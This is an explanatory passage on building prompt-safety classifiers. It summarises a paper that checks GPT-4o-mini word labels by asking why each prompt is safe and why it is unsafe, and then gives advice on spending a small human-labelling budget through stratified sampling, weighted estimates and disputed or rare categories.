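Language models tend to accept the premise of a question, so a model asked why a harmless request is unsafe may invent a reason. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use this confirmation bias to test whether a label can be trusted. Their guard marks the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe, and is trained on word labels from GPT-4o-mini.

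GPT-4o-mini answers two questions about each prompt, why it is safe and why it is unsafe, and lists the words that support each answer. For a safe prompt such as "How do I kill a computer process?", the model should accept the premise of the first question and reject that of the second. If it judges both premises correctly, the method keeps the words that appear in both answers. Otherwise, the method discards the word labels but keeps the prompt in the training data with its existing safe or unsafe label.

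A failed check therefore removes the word-level explanation but keeps the prompt, even a difficult one. Islam and Surdeanu report that the word labels agreed well with human judgement and generalised better than labels from a jury of several models. Results for the guard's main verdicts were mixed. Trained on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, the larger guard had an F1 of 70.0% on ToxicChat, compared with 61.2% for a prompt-only baseline of the same size. Trained on WildGuardMix, the medium-sized guard had an F1 of 55.3% on ToxicChat, compared with 57.9% for its baseline. The guard also used a new training objective, so the word labels may not have caused either difference.

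The method requires the correct label in advance, so a developer can't use it unchanged to label new examples. A developer could adapt it by asking both questions about an unlabelled prompt and accepting the label only if the model gives the same one both times, but this is untested. It would double the number of calls. It would catch a model that agrees with whatever the question assumes, but not one that consistently misses coded language.

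### Spending a small budget on human labels

The test set should come first, because without it the developer can't tell whether any of these measures worked. If 2% of real posts are violations, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, and an estimated recall of 80% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged posts separately.

Suppose that, of 100,000 posts, 5,000 get a flag from at least one labeller. People check 500 of the flagged posts and find 180 violations, then check 500 of the other 95,000 and find one. Each flagged post in the sample represents 10 posts and each unflagged one represents 190, so the estimate is 1,800 + 190 = 1,990 violations. The developer has to apply the same weights when calculating the student's precision and recall. The figure of 190 is very uncertain because it comes from a single post, but leaving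 out the unflagged posts would hide every violation that all the labellers missed.

Disputed training examples are the next priority for checking. If the request rates from *SafeAtlas-VL* held for the developer's data and the pipeline labelled the middle level as unsafe, checking 1,000 requests in that level would correct about 442 labels, compared with about 27 for 1,000 unanimously safe requests. Lu and Smith's repairs also worked much better when people relabelled texts on which the labeller had changed its answer than when they relabelled those with the highest entropy. A small share of the checks should still go to unanimous items, because labellers that all make the same error don't disagree.

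Disputed items cost more to label because people disagree about them too. One person's verdict on a borderline post may reflect that person's own views more than the policy, so it would be safer to have three annotators label each disputed item.

Rare policy categories need a reserved share of the labelling budget, or the common ones will use it up. With 3,000 judgements, for example, two people could label each of 750 test items and a third could settle about 100 disagreements, which takes 1,600. Another 900 would provide three opinions on each of 300 disputed training examples, leaving 500 for rare categories. If the generated data contains almost no violations in a category, labelling more of that data won't help, and the developer should use the category's share for real user reports or examples written by people.
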